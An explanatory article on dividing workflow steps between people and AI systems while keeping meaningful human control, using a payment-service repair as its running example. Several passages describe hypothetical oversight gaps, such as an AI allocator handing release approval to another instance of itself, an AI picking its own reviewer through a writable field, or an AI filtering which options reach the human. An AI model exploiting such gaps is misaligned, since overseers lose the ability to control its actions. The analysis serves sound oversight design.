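# Dividing tasks between people and AI systems while keeping meaningful human control

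## What is divided when people and AI systems share a task

A workflow is a written description of the steps that a piece of work needs and the order in which they come. Companies have long used workflows to divide work among their staff, and AI systems can now take over many of the steps. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, list retrieving literature, writing and debugging code, analysing data and designing experiments among the things that current systems do. A company can therefore write a step into a workflow and leave open whether a person or an AI system will carry it out, so that somebody or something settles the matter only once the work has begun. If a workflow leaves open who does each step, do people keep control of the steps that matter for safety? (Control in the sense that counts here, which philosophers call meaningful human control, requires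 that a system's behaviour answers to human reasons and that someone can fairly answer for it.)

The number of steps that people still perform in a task is a poor guide to how much they decide, because a person can make all the important decisions while doing almost none of the work, or do most of the work without deciding anything.

### A repair to a payment service

Suppose that a company's payment service has begun to charge some customers twice. Customers go on paying through the service while the repair is under way, and the company's workflow for such repairs has six steps:

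1. Reproduce the fault on a test copy of the service.
2. Write the fix.
3. Review the fix and report any defects.
4. Approve the release, or refuse it.
5. Deploy the approved version to the live service.
6. Watch the live service and decide whether to roll back, which means restoring the old version.

Four performers are available. Ada and Ben are engineers. X1 and X2 run separately, but they are instances of one AI model and share the same training.

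A *step* is one unit of work with stated inputs and a stated result. Step 3 takes in the changed code and a description of the fault, and its result is a list of defects, which may be empty. The *performer* of a step is the person or AI system that carries it out. *Design time* is when the company writes the workflow, and *run time* is when the team works one particular case through it, such as this week's double charges. If the company writes at design time that Ben approves releases, nobody has to choose an approver at run time. If it writes only that someone must approve, which the formal notations for workflows allow, an *allocator* has to pick the performer at run time. The allocator could be Ada, a fixed rule such as giving each step to whichever performer is free first, or an AI system that reads the case and hands out the steps.

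A step is *safety-relevant* if a wrong result can cause serious harm that later steps would not stop. Step 4 is safety-relevant because the approver could let through a fix that sends refunds to the wrong accounts. The faulty version would then go live at step 5, and a rollback at step 6 would prevent further wrong refunds but would not recover the money already sent. Step 6 is safety-relevant because no later step can catch a mistake made there. A performer who leaves a bad version running lets the losses grow, and one who rolls back a good version brings back the double charges.

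Whether step 3 belongs on the list depends on what the approver does at step 4. If the approver reads the code afresh, they may still catch a defect that the reviewer missed. If they only check that the reviewer listed no defects, a missed defect will reach the live service, so the review matters as much as the approval. The workflow is written the same way in both cases, so nobody can classify step 3 from the workflow alone. Step 5 is off the list only if a script installs exactly the approved version, as assumed here. An engineer or an AI system typing commands into the live service by hand could do a lot of harm.

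### Fitts's lists and the four functions

Engineers faced a version of this problem long before machines could write code. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited an 84-page report on the future of American air traffic control, in which he and nine co-authors sought a general answer to the problem of "dividing responsibility between men and machines". Their answer was a pair of lists with eleven entries, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reproduce and defend:

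| People seemed better in 1951 at | Machines seemed better in 1951 at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Reacting fast to control signals and applying great force with precision |
| Perceiving patterns in light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
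| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Taken literally, the lists imply that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. By 1962, Fitts had recognized that once researchers understand how a person performs a function well enough to model it, they should be able to build a machine that performs it at least as well. That would leave people with only the functions that nobody can yet model. By then Fitts thought his list "trivial and somewhat misleading", and the 1951 report had already conceded that the abilities of later machines could not be foreseen. The report stated that nobody had succeeded in building a machine that reasons inductively. Sixty years later, de Winter and Dodou cited machine learning as an example of inductive reasoning by machines, and chess and face recognition as activities in which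 computers sometimes beat people.

De Winter and Dodou still defend the list as a theory of which functions designers do automate, not as a method for deciding which ones they should. They argue that it captures the main regularity of automation, which is that designers automate a function where the machine surpasses the person. This description is persuasive, but it offers no reassurance about safety. If an allocator gives each step to the better performer, Ada and Ben keep approval and rollback only as long as they are better at them, and the allocation doesn't take into account whether a person ought to make those decisions.

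Critics found other faults, and some of them lead to deferred allocation. In 1994, William Rouse asked why a task should belong only to one performer when either the person or the computer could often do it acceptably. He distinguished static allocation from dynamic allocation, in which the performer can change during the work. Sidney Dekker and David Woods went further in 2002 and attacked the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths to compare. They saw this idea as resting on a "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can replace a person and leave the rest of the work unchanged. Dekker argued that handing work to a computer creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often ones nobody anticipated.

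The 1951 report already contains much of that worry. Fitts and his co-authors urged great caution about assuming that people can monitor a complex machine and take over when it breaks down. They expected a pilot who relied too heavily on the autopilot to lose some skill in flying by hand. Among the possible roles for air traffic controllers, they considered one in which semi-automatic machinery did most of the work and people performed certain critical functions. In the payment repair, that arrangement would put Ada or Ben at steps 4 and 6 and leave the rest to X1 and X2. But Fitts and his co-authors also held that nobody can decide well in an emergency without having followed the situation for a while beforehand. By that reasoning, an approver who saw nothing of steps 1 to 3 would have little basis for a decision.

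The lists treat a function as either the person's or the machine's. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) instead separated four functions that a designer can each automate to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They offered the model as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far, and they too held that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

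Step 6 of the repair shows what the model adds. Deciding on a rollback involves collecting figures on failed and duplicate payments, comparing them with an ordinary week, choosing between the two versions, and restoring the earlier one if that is the choice. The team could automate the collection completely, let X1 do most of the comparison, keep the choice with Ada and leave the restoring to a script. Whether step 6 is automated therefore has no single answer. Ada is still its performer, because the stated result of the step is a decision and she makes it.

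### Work, automation and authority

The model of 2000 describes how much of a function a machine takes on. Older scales of automation tend to combine this with a separate question, who has the right to accept or overrule the result. Endsley and Kiris's five levels of 1995 are an example. In the summary by MITRE, the American research organisation, the first level has no automation, and at the second the system suggests while the person decides and acts. At the third, the system decides and acts if the person agrees, and at the fourth it does so unless the person vetoes. At the fifth, the person has no part. No level fits a team that wants Ada to decide on the rollback and a script to perform it, because on this scale the system never acts without also deciding. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the American aviation authority's design standard, defines automation more narrowly,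 as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a person used to carry out. This definition does not include who has authority over the result.

For scientific research, Zheng and colleagues ask separately what activities an inquiry needs, which actor performs each one, and who holds authority, meaning permission to turn a contribution into a decision or action with consequences. Authority applies to particular actions, so one participant may propose an experiment, another approve it and a third stop it. In Co-Scientist, one of the systems they analyse, AI agents generate and rank hypotheses, and a human scientist selects which ones to test experimentally. An agent can also lack authority that its role seems to imply. For example, a "critic" may find a flaw but have no power to halt the work. A small example is enough to support the basic distinction, but the framework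 is conceptual, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that its proposed relationships have not yet been tested in real scientific settings.

Take step 2 of the repair. At first Ada writes the fix in an ordinary editor, and Ben holds the authority to release it.

If Ben writes the fix instead, in the same editor, the performer changes, but the degree of automation stays the same and Ben still decides whether to release it. He would then be judging his own code, which a sensible team may want to forbid. If Ada writes the fix as before but has a tool that searches the logs and ranks the likely causes, more of the step is automatic, but Ada is still the performer and Ben still decides. If Ada works without the tool and the company transfers Ben's right of release to X2, she still does all the writing with no more automation than at first, but no person decides whether her code goes live.

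Someone who looked only at who wrote the code would miss that loss of control. In the opposite arrangement, X1 and X2 perform steps 1, 2, 3 and 5, and Ada performs steps 4 and 6. This looks far more automated, but a person makes both safety-relevant decisions.

People who use AI systems seem to draw similar distinctions without relying on a theory of allocation. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of preferences about AI agents in daily life and work, participants judged separately how much work an AI should execute, how closely people should stay involved, how much the AI should lead, and where authority over consequential decisions should remain. They also valued taking part in some activities for the experience itself, apart from concerns about trust or money. These preferences suggest that a single "autonomy" setting would be the wrong control to give people, though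 they cannot show that an arrangement is safe.

Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) applies this distinction to workplaces that use AI. Suppose that X1 selects the figures that Ada sees at step 6. Ada has the right to decide, but X1 may have much of the effective control, because she cannot react to failed payments she is never shown. Zheng and colleagues likewise observe that an actor who controls which evidence or alternatives others see can shape a decision without any right of final approval. Espinal Maya matches the AI's superior information with formal authority and the worker's judgment with real authority. This seems backwards, because better information is what allows a party with no right to decide to influence the party that has that right.

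There is little research on these questions, at least in the literature that Espinal Maya reviewed. Of 120 papers, 14 dealt directly with decision authority and four with how firms divide tasks between people and AI, compared with 87 on the psychological and social side of work. But 76 of the 120 engage with Industry 5.0, a European policy programme for human-centred manufacturing, so the counts probably understate how much engineers and computer scientists know about allocation.

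For most steps of the repair, choosing who performs the step assigns only the work. Ben can refuse the fix whether X1 or Ada writes it. Steps 4 and 6 are different because their only result is a decision. Whoever performs one of these steps also holds formal authority over the decision, unless the workflow separately names someone who must confirm it. If a company leaves these two steps unassigned at design time, the allocator therefore determines who is in charge of the release and the rollback.

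That makes the allocator's authority unusually important. Zheng and colleagues treat reassigning an activity as an action that itself requires authority. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a paper on supply chains, places authority to distribute activities among participants at the top of its scale, as the form of delegation that most influences how a system behaves. AI systems already hold some authority of this kind. In the Virtual Lab, another research system that Zheng and colleagues analyze, a human researcher sets the objective and can redirect the inquiry, while an AI agent acting as principal investigator directs the other agents' discussions and coordinates the work that follows. If X1 were the allocator for the payment repair, and the workflow required only that someone approve the release, X1 could assign the approval to X2 without breaking any rule.

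## Describing a workflow without naming who performs each step

In the payment repair, X1 could hand the release approval to X2 because the company had written down too little about step 4. A brief description can be enough when a company knows who will do the work. If Ben always does the review, nobody has to explain where to find the code or how thorough to be, and his manager will probably notice if he stops doing it properly. A company that doesn't specify who will do a step can't rely on any of this, so it has to write down what a familiar colleague would already know.

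At a minimum, the specification of such a step needs inputs, a required result, a test for accepting the result, permissions and a time limit. Step 3 of the repair could look like this:

| Part of the specification | Step 3: review the fix and report any defects |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The changed code, the version now running, the description of the fault, and the test copy on which step 1 reproduced it |
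| Required result | A list of defects, possibly empty, with a way to reproduce each one, and a list of the files examined |
| Acceptance test | The list of files includes every changed file, and each reported defect occurs on the test copy |
| Permissions | Read the code and run the test copy; no changes to the fix and no access to the live service |
| Time limit | Two hours, after which the step goes back to the allocator |

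Unwritten knowledge causes the most trouble in the inputs. Ben may remember that the bank rejects refunds to closed accounts and check for them without a reminder. X1 will check only if the rule is in the material it receives or its training happens to suggest it.

Permissions have to be attached to the step rather than to whoever performs it. Companies usually grant access rights by job, so Ben may be able to change the live service while he reviews code, even though the review doesn't require it. If the company gives X1 the same standing rights because X1 sometimes reviews code, the allocator grants access to the live service every time it assigns a review.

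The acceptance test in the table catches a reviewer who skips a file or invents a defect, but not one who reads everything and overlooks a defect, because a flawless fix and a careless review both produce an empty list. Step 1 is much easier to test. Anyone can run the reproduction and see the double charge, so it hardly matters who produced it. Step 4 is harder to test than the review, since the only real test of an approval is to go through the evidence and decide again. Leaving the performer unnamed does the least harm where a good test exists, but safety-relevant steps lack one almost by definition, because a step would no longer be safety-relevant if a later check reliably stopped its wrong results.

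The time limit can determine who is able to perform a step, even if the workflow names nobody. Two hours is reasonable for an engineer and ample for X1. If the company cuts the limit to five minutes, Ada and Ben are excluded because they can no longer review the fix carefully. A required result can have the same effect, for instance if it includes a written comment on each of 3,000 changed lines.

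### Matching work with whoever does it

Workflow researchers dealt with steps that don't name a performer long before language models could review code. In *Workflow Resource Patterns* (2004), Russell, ter Hofstede and colleagues catalogued the ways workflow software can match work with workers, and examined how five commercial products supported them. They thought existing workflow languages handled the order of steps and the flow of data well but neglected the people doing the work. They call a performer a *resource*, which can be anything capable of doing work. A *work item* is one execution of a step in one case, such as the review of this week's fix.

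Four of their patterns differ in how much the designer settles in advance:

| Pattern | Original example | Step 3 written the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Direct allocation | Only Fred may fix the Bentley | Ben reviews the fix |
| Role-based allocation | A manager approves the travel request | A reviewer reviews the fix |
| Deferred allocation | Whoever the field "next resource" names assesses the damage | Whoever the field "next reviewer" names reviews the fix |
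| Capability-based allocation | An engineer with an aeronautics degree, an Airbus accreditation and over ten years' experience examines the airframe | Anyone with a record of reviewing refund code reviews the fix |

Direct allocation suits critical tasks because it keeps unsuitable performers out, but it gives the software no alternative when the named person has too much to do. Role-based allocation was the most common approach, and all five products supported it in some form. The designer names the role, and the company can wait until run time to decide who belongs to it.

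In capability-based allocation, a function written by the designer compares the work item with the software's records on each resource. In one example, the work item is the review of a $5 million audit, and the function admits only auditors whose signing authority exceeds that amount. Of the three people in the example, only an auditor who can sign for up to $10 million qualifies; the other two are an auditor limited to $4 million and a marketing manager. Such a function may find several suitable resources or none, so Russell and colleagues recommend ranking the matches and naming a default for when nobody fits.

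They use the name "deferred allocation" only for the pattern with the data field. In a wider sense, which is more useful for dividing work with AI systems, allocation is deferred whenever the performer is chosen at run time. Role-based and capability-based allocation then count as well, because they narrow the choice at design time without completing it.

Russell and colleagues also traced a work item from its creation to its end. When Ada finishes the fix, the software creates a work item for the review. It can offer the item to one resource, offer it to several at once, or allocate it to one resource without offering it first. An offer doesn't commit anyone to the work, and Russell and colleagues compare offering an item to several people with calling for a volunteer. Once a resource accepts, the item is allocated to that resource, which then starts the work, may suspend and resume it,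 and either completes it or reports a failure.

When AI systems can volunteer for a task, one may take it before a person can respond. X1 could accept the review within a second, before Ben had read the notification. In WebSphere MQ Workflow, one of the five products, the item would then disappear from Ben's list.

In this life cycle, the software creates, offers and allocates each item, and the resource controls every later transition, including the one to "completed". No state exists in which somebody else checks the result, so an item is complete when its performer reports that it is. This probably works in an office where people know and supervise one another. If the performer might be anyone, including a newly installed AI system, the acceptance test has to come between the performer's report and the next step.

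### The field with the performer's name

In the deferred pattern, the designer links the step to a data field. At run time, the software reads the field and sends the work to the name it finds there, so changing the value redirects future work. Two of the products, Staffware and WebSphere MQ Workflow, supported this directly.

Russell and colleagues noted two faults. The software may be unable to tell whether a value such as "Audit" refers to a person, a group or a role. Designers can prevent this by never using one name for two things. Russell and colleagues had no remedy for the second fault, which is that a data field can contain any value. Nothing ensured that the value matched an actual resource or determined what should happen if it didn't.

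A programmer today would prevent invalid names by letting the field accept only names from a current list. The list would still allow a valid name that is a bad choice, such as "X2" as the approver of the release. The field also tends to belong to the whole case, so performers of earlier steps may be able to write to it. If X1 writes the fix at step 2 and can also change the case data, X1 can pick its own reviewer. Whoever can write to the field is an allocator, even if the company's organisation chart doesn't show it. The patterns include restrictions that apply however the work is routed, such as authorisation and separation of duties (a rule that two steps must have different performers), but the data field doesn't provide them by itself.

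In principle, these patterns could have left open whether a person or a machine did the work. The definition of a resource includes plant and equipment, and one example assigns the extraction of core samples to whichever drill has been used least in the past three months. But Russell and colleagues concentrated on people, and none of their examples for these patterns has a person and a machine as candidates for the same work item. The patterns mostly left only the choice of person open until run time. Software usually fell outside the scheme. Under the automatic execution pattern, the designer marks a task such as "End of Day" as automatic in advance, and it runs without any resource.

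A rule like "a reviewer reviews the fix" used to implicitly guarantee human review because everyone in the reviewer role was human. If the company adds the AI system X1 to that role, the rule no longer guarantees this, even though the workflow's wording hasn't changed.

### Person or machine in the standard notation

Most companies that draw their workflows use BPMN, a notation maintained by the Object Management Group (OMG), an industry consortium. The current version, OMG's *Business Process Model and Notation* (2014), is meant to be readable for managers and precise enough to translate into software. Each step is a rounded box called a task, and most tasks have a type. Software AG, which sells a modelling tool, lists eight types: abstract, user, manual, service, script, business rule, send and receive.

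Several of these types determine whether a person or software performs a step. A user task is carried out by a person with the help of a software application, according to a definition an SAP employee quoted in a comment on OMG's *Section 10.2.3*. Camunda, whose software runs BPMN workflows, describes a manual task as one that somebody performs outside the system. Service and script tasks run software. A business rule task executes an automated decision, so a designer who chooses that symbol for step 4 of the repair removes the human approver.

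An abstract task has no type or marker. HEFLO's *Abstract Task*, a software vendor's guide, recommends it for early drafts, when people want to agree on the flow of work before deciding how to carry it out. The standard's general description of tasks also leaves the performer open. An IBM employee who requested a revision of OMG's *Section 10.2.3* quoted it as stating that an end-user "and/or applications" generally perform a task. She also objected to the claim that a task is work that nobody can break down further, because many designers choose to stop there. Their choice affects allocation, since a review drawn as one box goes to one performer, while a review split into "search for known errors" and "judge the effect on refunds" can go to two.

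A workflow diagram can leave open whether a person or a machine performs a task, but the workflow engine may require that choice before the workflow can run. A Red Hat customer reported that the company's engine did not support abstract (untyped) tasks, so every task needed a type before the model could be built. The customer wanted to keep such tasks in the model while the design matured, but Red Hat closed the request as "Won't Do".

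A designer can get around this by drawing step 3 twice, once as a user task for Ada and Ben and once as a service task for X1 and X2, with a branch in front that sends each case to one or the other. This is clumsy, but unlike the single untyped box, it lets everyone read the branch condition, which is the allocator, or at least the part of it that decides between people and machines.

Language models fit poorly into the older task types. A service task can call one, but the symbol is the same as for an exchange-rate lookup. Ait, Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot (2024), in *Towards Modeling Human-Agentic Collaborative Workflows*, point out that standard BPMN cannot show that a lane (the band of a diagram that belongs to one participant) belongs to an AI agent. Their extension adds a marker for this, along with a role (manager or worker) and a trust score from 0 to 100. A marked task can also show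 whether the agent reviews its own answer or gets feedback from other agents or a person. Where several agents work on the same problem, further symbols show how they reach a single answer, for instance by majority vote or a leading agent's decision.

The running example resembles the payment repair. A user reports a bug, a reviewer agent checks whether the report is valid, and two coding agents work on separate fixes. The reviewer agent picks one, and a human maintainer reviews it and resolves the bug. In standard BPMN, all five participants have the same kind of lane. With the extension, readers can see that the maintainer reviews one fix that an agent has already selected from two.

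That helps anyone checking who decides what, although Ait and colleagues have not yet tested the notation with users. The trust score is the weakest part. They suggest it could come from the underlying model or from how the agent is set up, but they do not explain how to measure it, even though a workflow may use it to decide where a case goes next.

The extension is also meant to make clear who is responsible for each task, which is nearly the opposite of leaving the performer open. The designer decides at design time which lanes belong to agents. Neither the standard nor the extension has a symbol meaning "a person or an AI system may do this". The untyped box comes closest, but a designer who has decided that either could do step 4 draws the same box as one who hasn't thought about it yet. If the step is safety-relevant, a company should want to know which is the case.

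### Drexler's roles and who may fill them

AI safety research offers a more radical version of leaving the performer open. Eric Drexler, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argues against picturing advanced AI as a single agent that plans in private and then acts. In his *open agency model*, people state a goal as a prompt, and generative models (systems that produce text or other output on request) propose many different plans. Separate critics help compare the plans, and task-oriented agents carry out the selected one in small steps, within a budget and a schedule. Others monitor the results, and the plans can be revised. Drexler has large undertakings in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug, and sees no problem with using a single agent for narrow tasks like playing a board game.

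The repair already has roughly this shape. Step 2 proposes a change, step 3 criticises it, step 4 selects or rejects it, step 5 carries it out and step 6 monitors the result. Drexler adds a note to prevent a misunderstanding: the model "describes roles and relationships, not the systems that fill those roles". Any role, or all of them, could in principle go to large models of any ability. Dividing the labour doesn't mean that each performer can do only its own part. X1 and X2 could fill all five roles, each with a different prompt, and the description of the roles would still fit. (Whether separating the roles makes very capable systems safe is another matter, and depends partly on whether they really work independently.)

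He has since written that choice is a human function in this model, with AI systems helping to evaluate and explain the options. This seems to take back part of the earlier note, because selecting a plan looks like one of the roles that any system could fill. The two statements are compatible if the note means only that the structure doesn't require a weak or specialised system in any role, while the later statement gives people the authority to choose however able the available systems are. On that reading, "any or all roles" can no longer include the final choice.

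The limit is narrower than it sounds, because in the same later essay he lists selecting plans among the roles of intelligent systems. He presumably means that machines narrow the options and people make the final choice, and his original model already assumes that most of what generative models produce gets thrown away. Suppose that X1 writes twenty fixes, X2 discards seventeen and Ada chooses among the remaining three. Ada makes the choice, as the model requires, but she can't choose the safest fix if X2 has discarded it. A company that wants to rely on "choice is a human function" therefore has to specify which options reach the person and who may remove one. Otherwise, the person controls only the last and perhaps the smallest part of the decision.

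### Whether a step stays the same when its performer changes

Everything so far assumes that the description of a step stays the same whoever performs it. Step 3 turns changed code into a list of defects whether Ben or X1 does it. This assumption is the substitution myth again. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, Dekker and Woods (2002) conclude that deciding who does what cannot improve the coordination of people and automation. ("MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", as in Fitts's lists.) They would instead ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

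Step 3 shows why the objection has force. When Ben reviews the fix, he lists its defects and also comes to understand the new code. If the service malfunctions at step 6, he has an idea of where to look. When X1 does the review, the list may be as good or better, but nobody on the team learns anything from the review. The specification doesn't capture this difference because it never required Ben to understand the code. Having X1 do the review may also change other people's work. Ada might write longer, less careful fixes once she knows that a tireless reviewer will check them.

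Still, I would not follow Dekker and Woods all the way.

Somebody has to review the fix, and if a company refuses to decide who does what, the matter will get settled anyway. The objection does show that a specification is incomplete if it describes only a step's inputs and outputs.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), who develop robots that work with human operators, agree that dividing up the tasks leaves out the coordination between those who perform them. In *Coactive Design*, they therefore specify how the participants depend on one another. Some dependencies are "hard", meaning that the work can't go ahead without help, as when a load is too heavy for the robot. Others are "soft", meaning that the robot could manage alone but would be faster or more reliable with a warning or a second opinion.

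To support a dependency, the designers have to provide three things. The participants must be able to see what matters about each other's work (observability), anticipate what the others will do (predictability), and influence it (directability). Johnson and colleagues work these requirements out in a table that lists, for each part of a task, who could perform it and who could support the performer. They then repeat the analysis with a different performer. For step 3, part of such a table might read:

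| Performer | Supporter | What the supporter can add | What the workflow must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | X1 | A search of every changed file for known kinds of error | Ben can see which files X1 searched and can order another search |
| X1 | Ben | Knowledge of refund rules that nobody wrote down | X1 lists the rules it assumed, and Ben can correct them and restart the review |
| X1 | X2 | A second reading, though with the same training and perhaps the same blind spots | The approver can see that no person took part in the review |

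The rows have the same inputs and required result, but their requirements differ. Dekker and Woods are right in this respect, and a blank for the performer's name is not enough.

Johnson and colleagues tested their approach in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. To automate the grasping and lifting, the team recorded a successful attempt as a script and played it back. The robot couldn't check its own grasp, and the script didn't let the operator check it either. After many failures, the team let the operator step through the script and see each action in advance, but any failure still meant abandoning the script and writing a new one. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip an action.

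During the five hose runs of the competition, the team used 50 scripts, and only half of them ran without intervention. The operator paused scripts about nine times per run to check progress and made about seven corrections. Eight scripts still failed, and the team recovered from all eight failures. The team also kept a way to control the robot's joints directly. This accounted for only 1 percent of the arm commands, but the team reported that three of the five runs would have failed without it.

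The team won with 52 points, against 39 for the runner-up. That is weak evidence for the method, since the 26 teams differed in many other ways, including how well their robots walked. The history of the script is more informative, because the team, the robot and the task stayed the same while the operator's part changed. But the team was reporting on its own work and gave no failure rate for the first version.

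Supporting a performer can also unintentionally change who makes a decision. Johnson and colleagues built on an earlier system by Terrence Fong, in which a robot that met an obstacle sent the operator a picture and asked whether it could drive through. If the operator didn't answer in time, the robot decided for itself. That may be sensible for a robot crossing rough ground. But if X1 monitored the payment service at step 6 and asked Ada whether to roll back, the same rule would make the choice of performer depend on whether Ada was at her desk or at lunch.

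Coactive design makes it more work to leave open who performs a step. The company has to work out each combination of performer and supporter it wants to allow for step 3, and check how each one affects the neighbouring steps, rather than write the step once and let anyone do it. If X1 reviews the fix, for example, the approver at step 4 needs time to read the code, which they would not need if they had followed Ben's review. The allocator can then choose any combination the company has worked out, but should have no way to choose any other.

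## Choosing the performer while the work is under way

Suppose the company has approved two ways of doing step 3 of the payment repair. Either Ben reviews the fix while X1 searches the files for known errors, or X1 reviews it while Ben corrects its assumptions about refunds. Ada has just finished this week's fix, so someone or something has to choose between the two. A person, a rule or trained model, and an AI system would each use different information to choose and would fail in different ways, so a company that plans to decide at run time also needs to specify which of them will decide.

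### A person assigns the steps

Ada can use information that no software has. She knows that Ben was up until four in the morning working on another fault, and that the finance director will expect a person to explain any wrong refund. But choosing a performer also takes some of her attention away from the repair.

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) describe Cocoa, a document editor that lets the user choose who performs each step of a task. They designed it for scientific researchers, after interviewing nine doctoral students who wanted AI help with finding and understanding papers but preferred to do the higher-level reasoning themselves. A researcher highlights a question in their project notes, and an AI agent proposes a plan. Each step has a switch that assigns it to the researcher or the agent. The agent makes the first assignments, and the researcher can change any of them and reword,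 add or delete steps. The agent stops and waits when it reaches a step assigned to the researcher.

The researcher can also take over a step partway through the work. If they dislike the agent's summary of common themes, they can read the papers and write their own. The agent can then continue from the researcher's conclusions.

Feng and colleagues first tested the editor with 16 researchers, who used it on open questions from their own projects and also used an ordinary chat window connected to the same agent. Participants found Cocoa easier to steer than the chat (median ratings of 4 and 3 out of 5), about as easy to use, and no more useful. They completed 86 steps across all their plans. They edited the wording 28 times but changed the performer only 15 times, so most assignments stayed as the agent had proposed. Most participants gave every step to the agent, including high-level steps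 that it had proposed to leave to them. Some were curious how it would do, and one said the session was too short to do any steps personally.

Seven of the 16 then used Cocoa for a week on real projects and kept more steps for themselves, including strategic decisions, close reading, running experiments and working out what was new about an idea. One participant often kept the last step of a plan because it concerned the main innovation, and they did not trust the agent with that. Another would have given the agent more steps at an earlier stage of the project.

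The comparison is informal, since the seven had volunteered to continue and may have liked the system more than the others did. Still, the change is plausible, and it matters for safety because people had the same switch in both studies, and under time pressure they mostly used it to step out of the work. Ada's situation, with customers being charged twice while she decides, is much closer to the 90-minute session than to the quiet week.

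Magentic-UI (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) is a Microsoft research prototype for tasks on the web and on the user's computer. It divides the job of assigning work between the user and an AI system. A lead agent called the Orchestrator writes a plan that names a performer for each step. The user edits the plan and has to accept it before work begins. Once work begins, the Orchestrator checks progress each round and decides who acts next. It can choose an agent that browses the web, one that writes code, one that handles files, or the user.

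The Orchestrator chooses by reading a short description of each performer. According to the description of the user, it should do its best with the other agents before asking the user for help. Apart from requests to clarify the task, people therefore get steps mainly when the agents are stuck. This is sensible for collecting tuna recipes, but it would be a poor way to assign the approval of a release. If X1 overlooked a serious defect and approved the faulty fix, it wouldn't be stuck, so the Orchestrator would have no reason to involve Ada.

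Magentic-UI always requests the user's approval before an action that its developers have labelled irreversible, such as uploading a file, and never before a harmless one, such as scrolling. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a language model determines whether to request approval.

To measure how much a little human help improves results, Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and work with files. On its own, the system answered 30.3 percent correctly. With a simulated user, a language model that had a human-written plan for each question, it answered 51.9 percent correctly, although it asked for help in only 10 percent of the tasks. This result somewhat overstates the benefit of dividing the work this way, because the simulated user also commented on the plans and supplied the final answer in 18 percent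 of the tasks, and in up to 6 percent it accidentally revealed the answer. When a stronger model without the written plans acted as the user, the score was 42.6 percent.

Twelve real people then ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and comparing ticket prices for an aquarium. Many edited the plan to add their own preferences. They wanted the system to ask before paying, but six saw no need for it to ask before adding an item to a shopping cart. One participant noticed that the system was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website but trusted the result anyway. Another accepted five recipes out of six as good enough. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which seems to describe the same sessions, adds that all twelve worked for a large technology firm and already knew how such agents operate. If people with that background let known errors pass,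 inexperienced users probably will too, at least when the consequences are minor.

### A rule or a trained model passes cases on

Mozannar and colleagues chose the wording of the user's description by trial and error, because they had no data showing when an interruption would have been right. In classification tasks, such as deciding whether a payment is fraudulent, such data often exists, because the correct answer eventually becomes known and a company can compare it with the model's answer and a person's. *Learning to defer* uses this data to train a model to pass some cases to a person.

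The idea grew out of older work on machines that may decline to answer. In 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow analysed when a character-recognition system should reject a doubtful character, given a fixed penalty for each rejection. The 2018 paper *Predict Responsibly*, by David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel, popularised the name "learning to defer". It also took into account that the person who receives the case makes mistakes too, and makes more on some cases than on others.

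The rule follows from a short calculation. For a case *x*, let *M(x)* be the expected loss if the model decides, *H(x)* the expected loss if the person decides, and *c* the cost of asking the person. Keeping the case with the model costs *M(x)* on average, and passing it on costs *H(x) + c*. The total loss is the sum of these amounts over all cases. If the person has time for any number of cases, the choice in one case doesn't affect the others, so the total is smallest when the allocator takes the cheaper option every time. It should therefore pass a case on exactly when

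*H(x) + c < M(x)*

A case can be very hard for the model and still not meet this condition, because the person may find it just as hard. If all errors are equally bad, *M(x)* and *H(x)* are the probabilities that the model and the person get the case wrong.

An invented example with 1,000 cases shows how much depends on sorting them well:

| Kind of case | Number | Model's error rate | Person's error rate | Errors if the model decides | Errors if the person decides |
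|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 700 | 1% | 2% | 7 | 14 |
| Middling | 200 | 8% | 5% | 16 | 10 |
| Hard | 100 | 30% | 10% | 30 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | | | 53 | 34 |

If asking is free, the allocator should leave the easy cases with the model and pass on the other 300. The total falls to 7 + 10 + 10 = 27 errors, fewer than either the model or the person would make alone. If asking costs money, the rule limits how much the company should pay. Suppose each error costs the company $1,000. The person's judgment then saves an average of $30 on each middling case and $200 on each hard one, so the company should consult them on a middling case only if that costs less than $30.

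Usually the person doesn't have time for every case the rule would send them. If they can take only 100, the allocator should choose the hard ones, where the person improves most on the model. The model then keeps the middling cases, and the total is 7 + 16 + 10 = 33 errors. The company can get the same result by raising *c* until only 100 cases qualify, which here means any value between 0.03 and 0.20 of an error.

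A single ranking is not enough when several people have different skills and limited hours. In a 2024 paper on fraud detection, Jean Alves and colleagues estimated how likely each analyst was to err on each case, then searched for the assignment that kept everyone within their limit at the lowest expected cost. This reduced the cost of errors by 8.4 percent on average, though the analysts were synthetic. In 2025, Cuong Nguyen, Thanh-Toan Do and Gustavo Carneiro built a limit on the distribution of work into the training itself. Their method also works when most experts have judged only some of the cases, as is normal in company records.

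Errors can come from misclassified cases as well as from limited capacity. Suppose the person has plenty of time, but the model misclassifies 30 of the hard cases as easy and keeps them. It gets 9 of those 30 wrong, where the person would have got 3 wrong, and the total is again 33.

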